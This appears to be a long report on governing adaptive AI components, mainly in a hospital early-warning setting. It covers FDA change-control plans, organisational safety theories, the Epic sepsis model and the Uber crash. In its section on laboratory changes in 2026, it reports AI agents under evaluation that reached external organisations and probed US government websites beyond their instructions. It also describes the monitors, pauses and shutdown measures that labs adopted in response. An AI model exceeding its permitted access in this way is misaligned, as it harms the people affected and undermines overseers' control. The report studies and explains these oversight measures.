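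FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what such a plan should contain for devices that use AI, and the agency issued a new edition under the same title in August 2025. The guidance is final but not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. Both editions call for three parts, and the 2024 text explains them in detail:

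- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. It states how often they will happen, whether software makes them automatically, and whether every device changes in the same way or each hospital gets its own version.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install it. It includes acceptance criteria fixed in advance and keeps test data separate from training data.
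- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, the effect of one change on another, and the effect of all of them together.

The manufacturer has to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, so that small losses do not build up unnoticed. If it compared each update only with the previous version and accepted a loss of one percentage point each time, five updates could take a model from 84 to 79 per cent without failing a test. Similarly, FDA requires a competitor that bases its application on an existing device to compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under that device's plan.

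When a new version fails its criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record it and leave the old version in place. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. That exception is reasonable when a computer crashed during the test, but it needs monitoring because each retest gives a poor version another chance to pass. A version with a 10 per cent chance of passing one test has a 27 per cent chance of passing at least one of three independent tests.

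A plan can't cover every change. If the supplier sold the warning model in the United States, the limits might work out as follows.

| Change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on newer records of the same kind of patient | Yes |
| Accepting readings from another make of blood-pressure monitor | Yes |
| A version for patients over 80, after retraining on more of their records | Possibly, if the original approval already included them |
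| Extending the model to children | Generally no, because it changes the patients for whom the device is meant |
| Letting the model cancel routine checks | No, because it changes the intended use |

A change that is in the plan will also probably need a new application if the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol, and selling the device without one can lead to legal action. Changing the plan itself usually requires an application too. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the 2025 edition of the guidance has a decision flowchart and example scenarios.

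The FDA will consider plans for updates that software makes automatically, but regards them as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for such updates and discuss them with the agency before applying. At the hospital, a program that adjusts the alert threshold every night could be required to keep it within a fixed range.

The plans work best for changes that the manufacturer makes on purpose. They can't authorise a change in the nurses' habits or the mix of patients, although FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance after each update. FDA also relies on the manufacturer to run its own tests properly. It doesn't intend to reassess whether changes made under an approved plan are adequate, though it can reject a plan if the manufacturer's quality system is poor enough.

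There is little public evidence about how well this works. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans for devices through all three of its main approval routes. This shows that manufacturers can get a plan approved, but not how many have used one or whether the updated devices stayed safe.

### European rules and road vehicles

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor devices after sale. Mirto and colleagues distinguish this legally binding duty from the non-binding official guidance on how the regulation fits with the EU AI Act.

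The AI Act's approach to changes in high-risk systems resembles the American plans. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Under both regimes, a supplier therefore gains the most by predicting its changes accurately.

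The Act also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A supplier that retrains the warning model on patients whom earlier alerts saved would have to address this risk. The Act requires post-market monitoring for high-risk systems but, as Flehmig and colleagues note, doesn't prescribe the techniques. A law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

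ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, has an iterative life cycle in which engineers return to the requirements and training data when tests or experience on the road reveal a weakness. Current road-vehicle standards don't recommend learning in service. A car that adjusted its model's weights while driving would use each change in traffic before anyone had tested it. A fleet of 100,000 such cars could soon contain 100,000 different models, and engineers would learn little about the rest by testing one. The maker can still learn from the fleet by collecting data, retraining a single model at its own site, and testing that model before installing it in any car.

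### Freezing or updating

Freezing a model preserves its test evidence, but its performance declines over time, as happened with most of the models that Vela and colleagues tested. Updating it may make it suit current patients better, but some of the evidence then describes the previous version.

A rough calculation can compare the two risks. The hospital has about 150 deteriorating patients in three months. If the frozen model's sensitivity has fallen from 80 to 76 per cent, it misses six more of them than before. Suppose an update would restore 80 per cent, but one update in ten has a fault that lowers sensitivity to 60 per cent. From the earlier table, the hospital would notice the fault after about 29 cases and six extra missed patients, and could then go back to the old version. Faults would therefore add an average of 0.6 missed patients per update, fewer than the six from keeping the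 frozen model, so the hospital should update. If the frozen model's sensitivity hasn't fallen at all, the same update adds risk without any benefit.

The rate of one faulty update in ten is an assumption, and the result also depends on the hospital's ability to notice a fault and undo it. If an agent can give drugs, its first mistake might kill somebody, so the hospital couldn't wait for 29 cases.

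Freezing a component is safer when its surroundings are stable and its failures are rare but severe, because field data would then reveal a bad update too late. Freezing also suits components whose evidence took extensive testing to gather, such as a car's collision-avoidance system tested over millions of kilometres. The hospital's fixed blood-pressure limits should rarely change, because the argument for the learned model depends on them.

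Updating is safer than keeping the old model when the right answers have changed, as with the new definition of sepsis, or when the current version has a known dangerous fault or a known security hole. In these cases, keeping the old model would only preserve evidence for a claim the hospital already knows is false. Updating is also easier to justify when outcomes are frequent, each mistake is minor and the hospital has practised restoring the old version.

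Richard and colleagues suggest freezing the parts of an agent that carry out actions while letting its memory change. At the hospital, the agent could keep making notes while its permissions and the limits on its requests stayed the same. The notes could still influence which patients it puts first, so partial freezing protects patients only from the actions that the frozen parts can block.

The hospital can also keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was approved, and give both versions a sample of real cases. Suppose two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 4 cases in 100, while the agent on the wards disagrees with the frozen copy on 12. The higher rate suggests that the agent's notes have changed its advice. It doesn't show which version is right, since the frozen copy also becomes outdated, so doctors would have to examine the cases on which they differ. The hospital can run this comparison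 only if the supplier agrees to keep the old version available.

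## Organising development, operation and oversight

When the hospital compares its working agent with a frozen copy, doctors have to examine the cases on which the two disagree. They need a list of those cases, the skill to judge them, the authority to act on what they find, and time to do the work. Organisational design here means allocating information, skill, authority and time among the people who build, run and check a system.

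Reviewers' time is the easiest requirement to overlook when arranging oversight. If two doctors each review ten cases a week and spend 20 minutes on each case, the reviews take 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours. The hospital needs to name the two doctors and also reduce their other duties to make time for the reviews.

### Where people can notice a change

A sensible starting rule is to give information, authority, skill and time to the people who work where a system's behaviour changes and to those who can notice the change. For example, if a ward's new blood-pressure monitors cause a burst of false alarms, the nurses will notice within a shift, so they should know whom to call and have the authority to stop the alerts.

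The rule works poorly when a change happens in one place and its effects appear in another. The supplier's engineers know that they retrained the model, and the nurses know that alerts now come later, but neither group knows both facts. Some effects are also spread too thinly for anyone at a single site to notice. Suppose a new version misses one extra patient a month at each of 20 hospitals. The staff at each hospital would probably attribute that to chance, but someone who read all 20 hospitals' records would see 20 extra missed patients in the first month.

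People also never record much of what they notice. Kang and Shaw describe how NASA's engineers share important knowledge informally, and how the reasons behind a design are lost when the people who remember them leave. They cite Chernobyl, where the operators had not received important details of the reactor's design. The hospital's senior nurse may know that the alert threshold is low on one ward because of a death two winters ago. If she retires without writing that down, her successor may raise the threshold.

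So the rule works for frequent, visible changes. For rare or scattered changes, the hospital also needs somebody further away who can compare reports. Four older theories of organisations help explain why it is hard to combine the two.

### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He classified systems by two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly, with little slack and few chances to stop or make substitutions. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled. Nuclear power stations are both complex and tightly coupled, so small faults in them can combine faster than anyone can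 understand what is happening.

Complexity is a reason to give local staff the freedom to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling is a reason to keep control central and drill responses in advance, because nobody has time to confer. Perrow thought an organisation couldn't fully do both.

For adaptive components, the theory predicts surprises from combinations that no team tested, with the most harm where nothing slows their effects. The hospital's warning model is complex but fairly loosely coupled, because a nurse looks at the patient before anybody gives treatment. An agent that orders drugs directly would remove that pause. The classification is useful because it helps managers notice delays and stopping points that they might otherwise cut as waste.

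Perrow's theory doesn't depend on technology changing slowly, so in that respect it transfers well to AI agents. But Perrow classified plants with a fixed physical layout. An agent can move from loose to tight coupling when somebody gives it access to the pharmacy, so the hospital would have to repeat the classification after each new permission. The theory is also hard to test, because Perrow gave no measure of complexity or coupling and no accident rate, and anyone can explain away a safe system by saying it was less complex than it looked.

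### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that seemed to do better than Perrow's theory predicted. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the operators of an electricity grid and a nuclear plant. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts describe a carrier's flight deck, where even the most junior sailor who sees a danger can suspend flight operations without asking a superior. Officers may criticise the decision later, but they don't punish the sailor for being wrong.

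Aircraft carrier flight decks offer a partial answer to Perrow's dilemma, which is that complex, tightly coupled systems need both central control and local discretion. The crew follows a strict hierarchy in routine work, but when trouble starts, authority moves to whoever has the relevant knowledge. *Collective Mind in Organizations* (Weick and Roberts, 1993) adds that safety on the deck depends on each person attending to how their task fits with others' tasks. This research suggests that a hospital will catch more of an AI agent's mistakes if junior staff can stop the agent and managers treat small oddities as warnings.

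The findings suffer from selection bias because the researchers chose organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed. Scott Sagan examined the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found enough near-disasters to favour Perrow's view. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that air traffic control is safe partly because controllers keep aircraft far apart, which makes the system loosely coupled. On that reading, the organisations did well because their designers had avoided the conditions Perrow warned about.

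Carrier crews achieve their record despite constant turnover. They repeat the same operations with much the same equipment thousands of times, and new sailors learn from people who know what a normal landing looks and sounds like. Suppose 60 nurses work on the hospital's three wards, where 50 patients deteriorate each month, and the supplier installs a new version every month. On average, a nurse sees fewer than one deteriorating patient per version and answers about four of the 235 monthly alerts. That is too few for her to learn how a version goes wrong before the next one replaces it.

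The permission to stop work therefore transfers better than the ability to spot problems from experience. The hospital could keep some of that experience useful by having fewer releases, or by telling nurses with each release which kinds of patient the new version scores differently.

### Towards the edge of safe operation

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, thought that organisations gradually move towards accidents while everybody behaves reasonably. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he describes people working within three limits. The organisation loses too much money beyond the first, staff have too much work beyond the second, and an accident happens beyond the third. Managers push activity away from the first limit and staff push it away from the second, so both pressures tend to cause what he called migration towards the third.

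Protective layers can hide this migration. If a ward has routine rounds, alerts and fixed blood-pressure limits, skipping a round usually has no visible effect because the other two still work. Rasmussen also stressed that several groups migrate at once, each unaware of how much of the safety margin the others have used up. One of his examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each made decisions that narrowed the margin.

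At the hospital, managers might lengthen the gap between night rounds from four hours to six because the alerts work well, and the supplier might shorten its tests to meet a release date. With an adaptive component, the limit of safe operation can also move, which Rasmussen's picture doesn't emphasise. A six-hour gap that was safe when the model flagged 80 per cent of deteriorating patients may be unsafe once the model flags only 70 per cent, even though the nurses haven't changed anything.

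Rasmussen's theory seems to need the least adjustment of the four for fast-changing technology, because he wrote it in response to technology and markets changing faster than management and regulation. Its evidence comes mostly from accidents that investigators reconstructed afterwards, and hindsight can make the earlier decisions look more like a steady movement towards the limit than they were. A hospital also can't use the theory to work out how far it is from the limit.

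### Teams and the gaps between them

Melvin Conway observed in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that organisations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. In one of his examples, a research firm assigned five people to one compiler and three to another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three. Parts built by teams that rarely talk to each other tend to fit together badly.

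Later work gave the idea some statistical support. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) used organisational measures to predict which parts of Windows Vista would fail. These included the number of engineers who had worked on a component and how far up the hierarchy their common manager sat. The predictions had a precision of 86 per cent and a recall of 84 per cent, better than those based on measures of the code. The study covered one product at one company, and difficult components may attract both more engineers and more faults.

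For learned components, Conway's law predicts trouble between data collectors, model developers, product developers and users, and interview studies have found it. Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed 14 people at Microsoft and surveyed 551. Finding and managing data was a leading difficulty for both new and experienced teams. Models were also hard to keep as separate modules, so when teams divided the work in the usual way, each was exposed to the others' changes.

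*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) drew on interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, including some outside large technology firms. Problems were concentrated at three handovers, where teams agreed requirements, supplied training data, and fitted the model into the product. Data scientists often received vague goals, and nobody was clearly responsible for the quality of the data. A follow-up, *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), combined 50 earlier studies, which had more than 4,700 participants in total, and found similar problems across the literature.

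In *"We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production"*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers who ran models in products such as chatbots and self-driving cars. The engineers released changes to a few users first, kept old versions as fallbacks and added simple rules around the model. They also complained that alerts wore them out.

All of these studies rely on practitioners' accounts of their own work, so they show which difficulties are common but can't show that a different structure would have prevented them. The interviews also took place before most organisations used agents. Agents add handovers that no project plan contains, such as when one agent writes notes that another later reads. Conway's law may still apply, but teams can't anticipate every such handover by arranging who talks to whom. At the hospital, the remedy is to bring a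 nurse, a data analyst and the supplier's engineer into the same monthly meeting, and to add the pharmacist on the day the agent gains access to the pharmacy.

### A sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals used

The Epic sepsis model is a real model similar to the hospital's warning model. Epic, a large American supplier of patient-record systems, built it into software that hundreds of hospitals used. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

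Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance. At Michigan the score was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis. About one in eight alerts was for a patient with sepsis. The model had some value, because it identified 183 patients with sepsis to whom doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, but it took nearly 7,000 alerts to do so.

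The study covered a single teaching hospital, and Epic replied that the study did not account for the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. This tuning is an organisational problem because knowledge was split between Epic, which had built the model, and the hospitals, which knew their own patients. Tuning also required people with statistical skill and spare time, which many hospitals didn't have, and there was no arrangement for combining results from hundreds of sites.

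*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the weeks before and after the hospitals' first Covid patients. Daily alerts rose by 43 per cent while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent, so alerts per patient more than doubled. At Michigan, a committee of hospital staff that governed clinical AI switched the model off in April 2020 (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*). The committee had the information, skill and authority to notice the change and act on it without waiting for the supplier.

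In 2022 Epic revised the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found that the original model ranked patients well when it could use data from the whole stay. Its accuracy fell close to chance when the researchers used only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently learned in part from doctors' suspicions. A hospital is more likely to discover this if the people evaluating the model know when doctors order which tests.

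### The supervisor in the Uber test car

*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) uses the investigation into Elaine Herzberg's death in Arizona in March 2018 to examine a wider range of risks than the two failures to which the death is often attributed. Those are the failure of the software, which never settled on how to classify her, and that of the woman behind the wheel, who was looking at her phone. The paper sorts the sources of risk into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural ones. Epistemic sources concern what people knew or could have found out.

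The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation identified several organisational factors. In October 2017 Uber cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, so a single operator had to watch the road and deal with the car's messages. Its engineers had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking to prevent interference with their own system. To avoid braking for false alarms, they had also programmed a one-second delay after the software detected an imminent collision. The self-driving division had no separate safety department. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

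Each of these decisions could have seemed reasonable to the person who made it, and together they fit Rasmussen's account. The delay relied on the operator reacting in that second. Removing her colleague and leaving the recordings unwatched made her less likely to do so.

Macrae studied a single accident using documents that others had produced, so his categories can help in the search for causes but don't show how much each one contributed. The court case was narrower than his analysis. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

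### When a human supervisor is a real control

A human supervisor can prevent harm only with an accurate picture of what the system is doing, the authority to intervene, and enough time to do so. Richard and colleagues also ask for a manageable workload, because a person supervising many agents runs short of attention and time. They conclude that having a person nominally in charge is not enough to count as human oversight.

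The Uber operator had the authority to take the wheel at any moment, but she did not have an accurate picture of the situation. The car's warning sounded about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react. The investigators thought that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road throughout, but people find it hard to keep watching when a machine usually works without their help.

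Experiments support this. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. Students without an automated aid missed 3 per cent of the events they had to report, while those with a mostly reliable aid missed 41 per cent of the same events when the aid failed to flag them. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when it failed.

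Training doesn't remove the effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Radiologists at all levels of experience rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced rated 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 46 per cent. The readings were a test with no patient waiting, so the drop may be larger or smaller in a clinic.

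Explanations and status displays don't always help people supervise a system. Richard and colleagues report that displays of a system's workings tend to improve people's awareness, but some add to their mental load, and an explanation can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. In studies of remote supervision, the time available to intervene often predicts success better than the supervisor's experience does. Early studies of people who supervise software agents find that they check selectively, where they expect trouble, because they can't follow everything the agents do.

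The hospital can calculate how many requests a nurse has time to check. Suppose she needs 90 seconds to check one of the agent's requests properly. At 40 requests an hour, checking takes the whole hour and leaves no time for patients. At 60, even a nurse who did nothing else would have to approve a third of the requests unread. Telling her to be more careful won't help, so the hospital has to reduce the number of requests that need approval, for instance by letting the agent book routine scans and sending her only the urgent ones.

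Supervisors can trust a system too little as well as too much. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, work through an invented example in which software recommends an order for aircraft to land. They based it on a real incident in 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to bring in an aircraft short of fuel sooner. If the controller can't understand a recommendation quickly, she may ignore the software from then on, or follow it without understanding it. They trace both reactions to the same causes, such as a recommended order that keeps changing, and suggest watching for unusual patterns in which recommendations operators accept. The example is a way to find such risks during design, and they haven't measured how often either reaction occurs.

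An approval rate doesn't show whether nurses trust the agent or aren't paying attention, but a hospital could borrow a method from airport security, where software inserts pictures of imaginary weapons into X-ray images of real bags to test the screeners. The agent's software could occasionally show a nurse a wrong recommendation and block it if she approves it. If nurses reject 12 of 20, the estimated share they catch is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 39 to 78 per cent. This measure is crude, and staff would have to agree to it. But it would let the hospital test a safety case's claim that "a nurse will catch the agent's errors", and a result of 60 per cent would be evidence against that claim.

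### What the laboratories changed in 2026

The July incidents, in which models under evaluation reached external organisations, led OpenAI and Anthropic to change who may start, continue and stop their work. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI used the pause to harden its research environments and extend monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also temporarily halted some of this training.

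OpenAI paused training again in September, after its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

Pauses are temporary, so the lasting changes are in the rules for continuing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company describes turning these into full safety cases as an aspiration. The proposal would move the safety argument from release to training, as defenders of safety cases had asked. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that a monitor would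 alert a person on call and could pause a run automatically, and that developers would store agents' transcripts so that nobody could alter them. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of models inside the company or by customers.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider arrangement that divides a model's life into research, internal use and external use, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one to the next. The company says it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example. Frontier training has no live connection to the internet, which in Perrow's terms loosens the coupling between a model's mistake and the outside world. An internal advisory group "may" review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee them, so it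 is unclear which decisions reach either body.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the same plans, adds that research workloads stop producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. How much this helps depends on how soon somebody gives the instruction. An agent that takes a step every two seconds takes about 17 steps in 35 seconds, but it takes 150 before that if the person on call needs five minutes to read the alert and decide. With 1,000 agents running, the five-minute delay allows 150,000 steps, so the automatic pause matters more than the speed of the manual one.

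Anthropic's largest changes came at the end of November. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

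Nearly all of this information comes from the companies. Outsiders can see that a model hasn't gone on sale, but they can't see a paused training run, a reassigned engineer or a safety review. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is sufficient. The 14-day wait exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts. The commentary accepts that something probably did move, because by its account the company also told investors about a delay, and false statements to investors carry legal risk.

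Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei conceding that, in Anthropic's long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic did let METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine internal data and interview staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had a year earlier. If that is right, six weeks at the new pace bring about as much improvement as twelve at the old one, and the people who check the models have to work faster to keep up.

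The two companies have written down more conditions for continuing work, and they have stopped work several times, to some disadvantage to themselves. Nobody has yet published results showing that these measures made incidents rarer or less serious.

### Who does what at the hospital

*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) describes three layers for managing the risks of highly automated systems. The first covers the technology and its users, the second management and operations, and the third regulation. The middle layer coordinates design, operation and maintenance between companies, and preserves knowledge when systems outlast the people who built them. The table below belongs to that layer and assigns named roles to each assumption from the hospital's assurance case.

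The change panel consists of the lead doctor for acute care, a senior nurse and a data analyst. The safety officer reports to the hospital's board and had no part in buying the model. The last row applies only if the supplier replaces the model with an agent.

| Assumption | Owner | Approves a change | Reads the monitor | May switch off or restrict | Reviews that decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
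| Blood pressures arrive in the expected format and units. | Records manager | Records manager, with a senior nurse | Technician on call | Automatic check, or the technician | Safety officer |
| A nurse can reach the patient within ten minutes. | Senior nurse on each ward | Director of nursing | Senior nurse, weekly | Nurse in charge of the shift, who may also call in staff | Safety officer |
| The supplier is running the tested version. | Contracts manager | Change panel | Contracts manager, daily | Contracts manager, or the duty manager at night | Safety officer |
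| Only the three wards use the scores. | Head of data | Change panel | Head of data, monthly | Head of data | Safety officer |
| The model flags 80% of emergency transfers. | Lead doctor | Change panel | Two doctors from outside the panel, with an analyst | Lead doctor on all wards, nurse in charge on one | Board's safety committee |
| The agent's notes stay within agreed limits. | Senior pharmacist | Change panel | Pharmacist, from a weekly sample | Pharmacist, or the nurse in charge | Safety officer |

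The second row corrects an earlier weakness, where a senior nurse was responsible for slow responses but could only report them every night. Now the nurse in charge can call in staff, and the director of nursing, who controls the budget, has to approve any change to the ten-minute limit. If the director won't pay for more staff, she has to accept the longer limit under her own name.

The arrangement in the table will still fail if the people named in it have no time to do the work. Most reviews go to one safety officer, so that post needs a deputy to cover holidays and illness. Every owner also needs to record the reason for each threshold so that the next owner understands its purpose. The hospital could test the arrangement by asking the nurse in charge at three in the morning to show how she would stop the alerts, and timing her.

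### Independence and closeness

People close to the work notice problems first and understand them best, but they also have reasons to overlook them. A supplier's engineer has a release date to meet, and a lead doctor may have argued for buying the model. An independent reviewer has less to lose from bad news, but sees mostly what others choose to report and may need weeks to learn what the nurses already know.

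Uber's test division had people close to the work but hardly anyone independent of it, and nobody acted on the operators' inattention. Michigan's committee was close to the patients but independent of Epic, and it switched the model off within weeks of the first Covid cases. Two cases can't settle the matter for either side, but they suggest that a reviewer's independence from the people who profit from the model matters more than distance from the wards.

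The hospital can also let staff near the patients stop the model at once, and have someone more independent decide when to restart it. A calculation with invented figures shows why stopping it should be easy. About 600 patients deteriorate each year, or 0.8 in a 12-hour night. Suppose the model normally flags 80 per cent of them and nurses scoring by hand catch 60 per cent. A needless stop for one night then leads to an average of 0.16 more missed patients. Now suppose a faulty version flags only 30 per cent. If a committee takes a week to act, the hospital misses about 5.8 more patients than with the normal version. If the nurse in charge stops the model at once and technicians restore the old version by morning, it misses only 0.16 more. She could stop the model needlessly about 34 times for each real fault before the hospital missed more patients than it would by waiting for the committee.

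The balance changes if nurses are out of practice at scoring by hand, or if repeated stops lead them to ignore the model altogether. It also depends on nurses using their power to stop the model. They probably won't if managers treat a needless stop as a mistake, so the hospital would do well to follow flight-deck practice and, if it has to criticise the decision, do so without punishing the nurse.

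Restarting the alerts needs closer scrutiny, because everyone who finds them convenient will want them back. The safety officer should see the original logs as well as the owner's summary, and should be able to refuse a restart without the agreement of the people who chose the model. She can check the threshold, the wards and the hospital's own records, but she can see the supplier's training data and test results only as far as the contract allows.

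## Responsibility across suppliers, operators and regulators

The hospital's safety officer can demand some evidence from the supplier because the hospital has a contract with it. Other organisations affect one another without a contract, and may not know they are connected until something goes wrong.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by more than 600 points in about ten minutes, erasing roughly $800 billion of market value. Some shares that normally cost tens of dollars sold for a penny, and others for more than $100,000. Prices recovered most of the loss within minutes. In *Large-Scale Complex IT Systems*, Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues (2012) write that the crash began with one urgent order to sell $4.1 billion of futures (contracts to trade at a fixed price on a later date), and that no software bug caused it. Automated trading programs belonging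 to competing firms reacted to the sale and to one another.

According to the inquiry by two US market regulators, the seller's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

A simplified calculation shows why the other firms mattered. Suppose each contract changes hands five times in the minute after the program's order to sell it, including the program's own sale. Every 100 contracts traded in one minute then lead to 45 extra trades in the next (0.09 × 5 × 100), and volume settles at about 1.8 times its normal level. If each contract changes hands 15 times, every 100 trades lead to 135 more, and volume grows by more than a third every minute. Volume keeps growing if each contract changes hands more than about 11 times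 (1/0.09).

The seller could have tested whether the program kept to 9 per cent, and a careful reviewer of that program could have asked why it had no price limit. But the number of resales also depended on other firms, which kept their methods secret and could change them without consulting anyone. Testing each firm's program separately wouldn't have revealed that number, because it depended on which programs were trading together that afternoon.

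The fall in the futures market stopped after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds. The exchange didn't need to understand the programs to do this. But the pause covered only that market, and some individual shares kept collapsing for minutes afterwards.

Sommerville and colleagues call such an arrangement a coalition of systems. The systems have separate owners, who cooperate, sometimes reluctantly, because it suits them. The owners agree on how their systems exchange information, but nobody designs the whole, and owners can add, change or withdraw their systems as they like. Sommerville and colleagues argue that ordinary software engineering relies on three assumptions that never hold in a coalition: an owner controls development, people make decisions on technical grounds, and the problem has a clear boundary.

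The word "never" makes the first assumption too strong, since the Chicago exchange had enough authority to stop trading. Control in a coalition may be partial, and it is worth finding out who has it. In the coalition of six hospitals that share an ambulance service, for example, the service can limit how many urgent requests it accepts from each hospital.

Sommerville and colleagues also think that coalitions almost certainly could not be certified using the practices of 2012, and they call for research into certifying them in stages. In the meantime, each member has to make its own system robust enough to survive failures elsewhere in the coalition.

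### Three layers of monitoring

The three layers that Burton and McDermid describe help show who should notice this kind of problem. At each layer, people must decide what to observe, how to tell a real deviation from a temporary one, and how to respond.

| Layer | What people monitor | What they can adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Technical and human factors | Unfamiliar inputs, faulty components, and how often an operator or safety program intervenes | The system's behaviour within planned limits, or who is in control |
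| Management and operations | Whether the assurance case's assumptions still hold, and patterns in operators' interventions | The tests, the operating domain, maintenance and the design |
| Regulation and governance | Gaps between predicted and actual risk, causes of accidents and near misses, and public views of the risk | Conditions for approval, technical rules and standards |

A British government advisory body has proposed separating the approval of self-driving cars before sale from the monitoring of cars in use. The manufacturer would first submit a safety case. An "in-use regulator" would then compare actual events with a target, such as one hazardous event in 10 million hours. If one manufacturer missed the target, the regulator could work with that company, but if every manufacturer missed it, the technical rules might be incomplete.

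The regulator would need data from many cars. Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 cars on the road, each driven for 300 hours a year. At the target rate, the fleet would average 0.3 hazardous events a year. A fleet five times as dangerous would average 1.5, but would have none in about one year in five. Burton and McDermid therefore suggest that companies also report possible leading indicators, such as the number of operators' interventions, software updates and changes to the assurance case.

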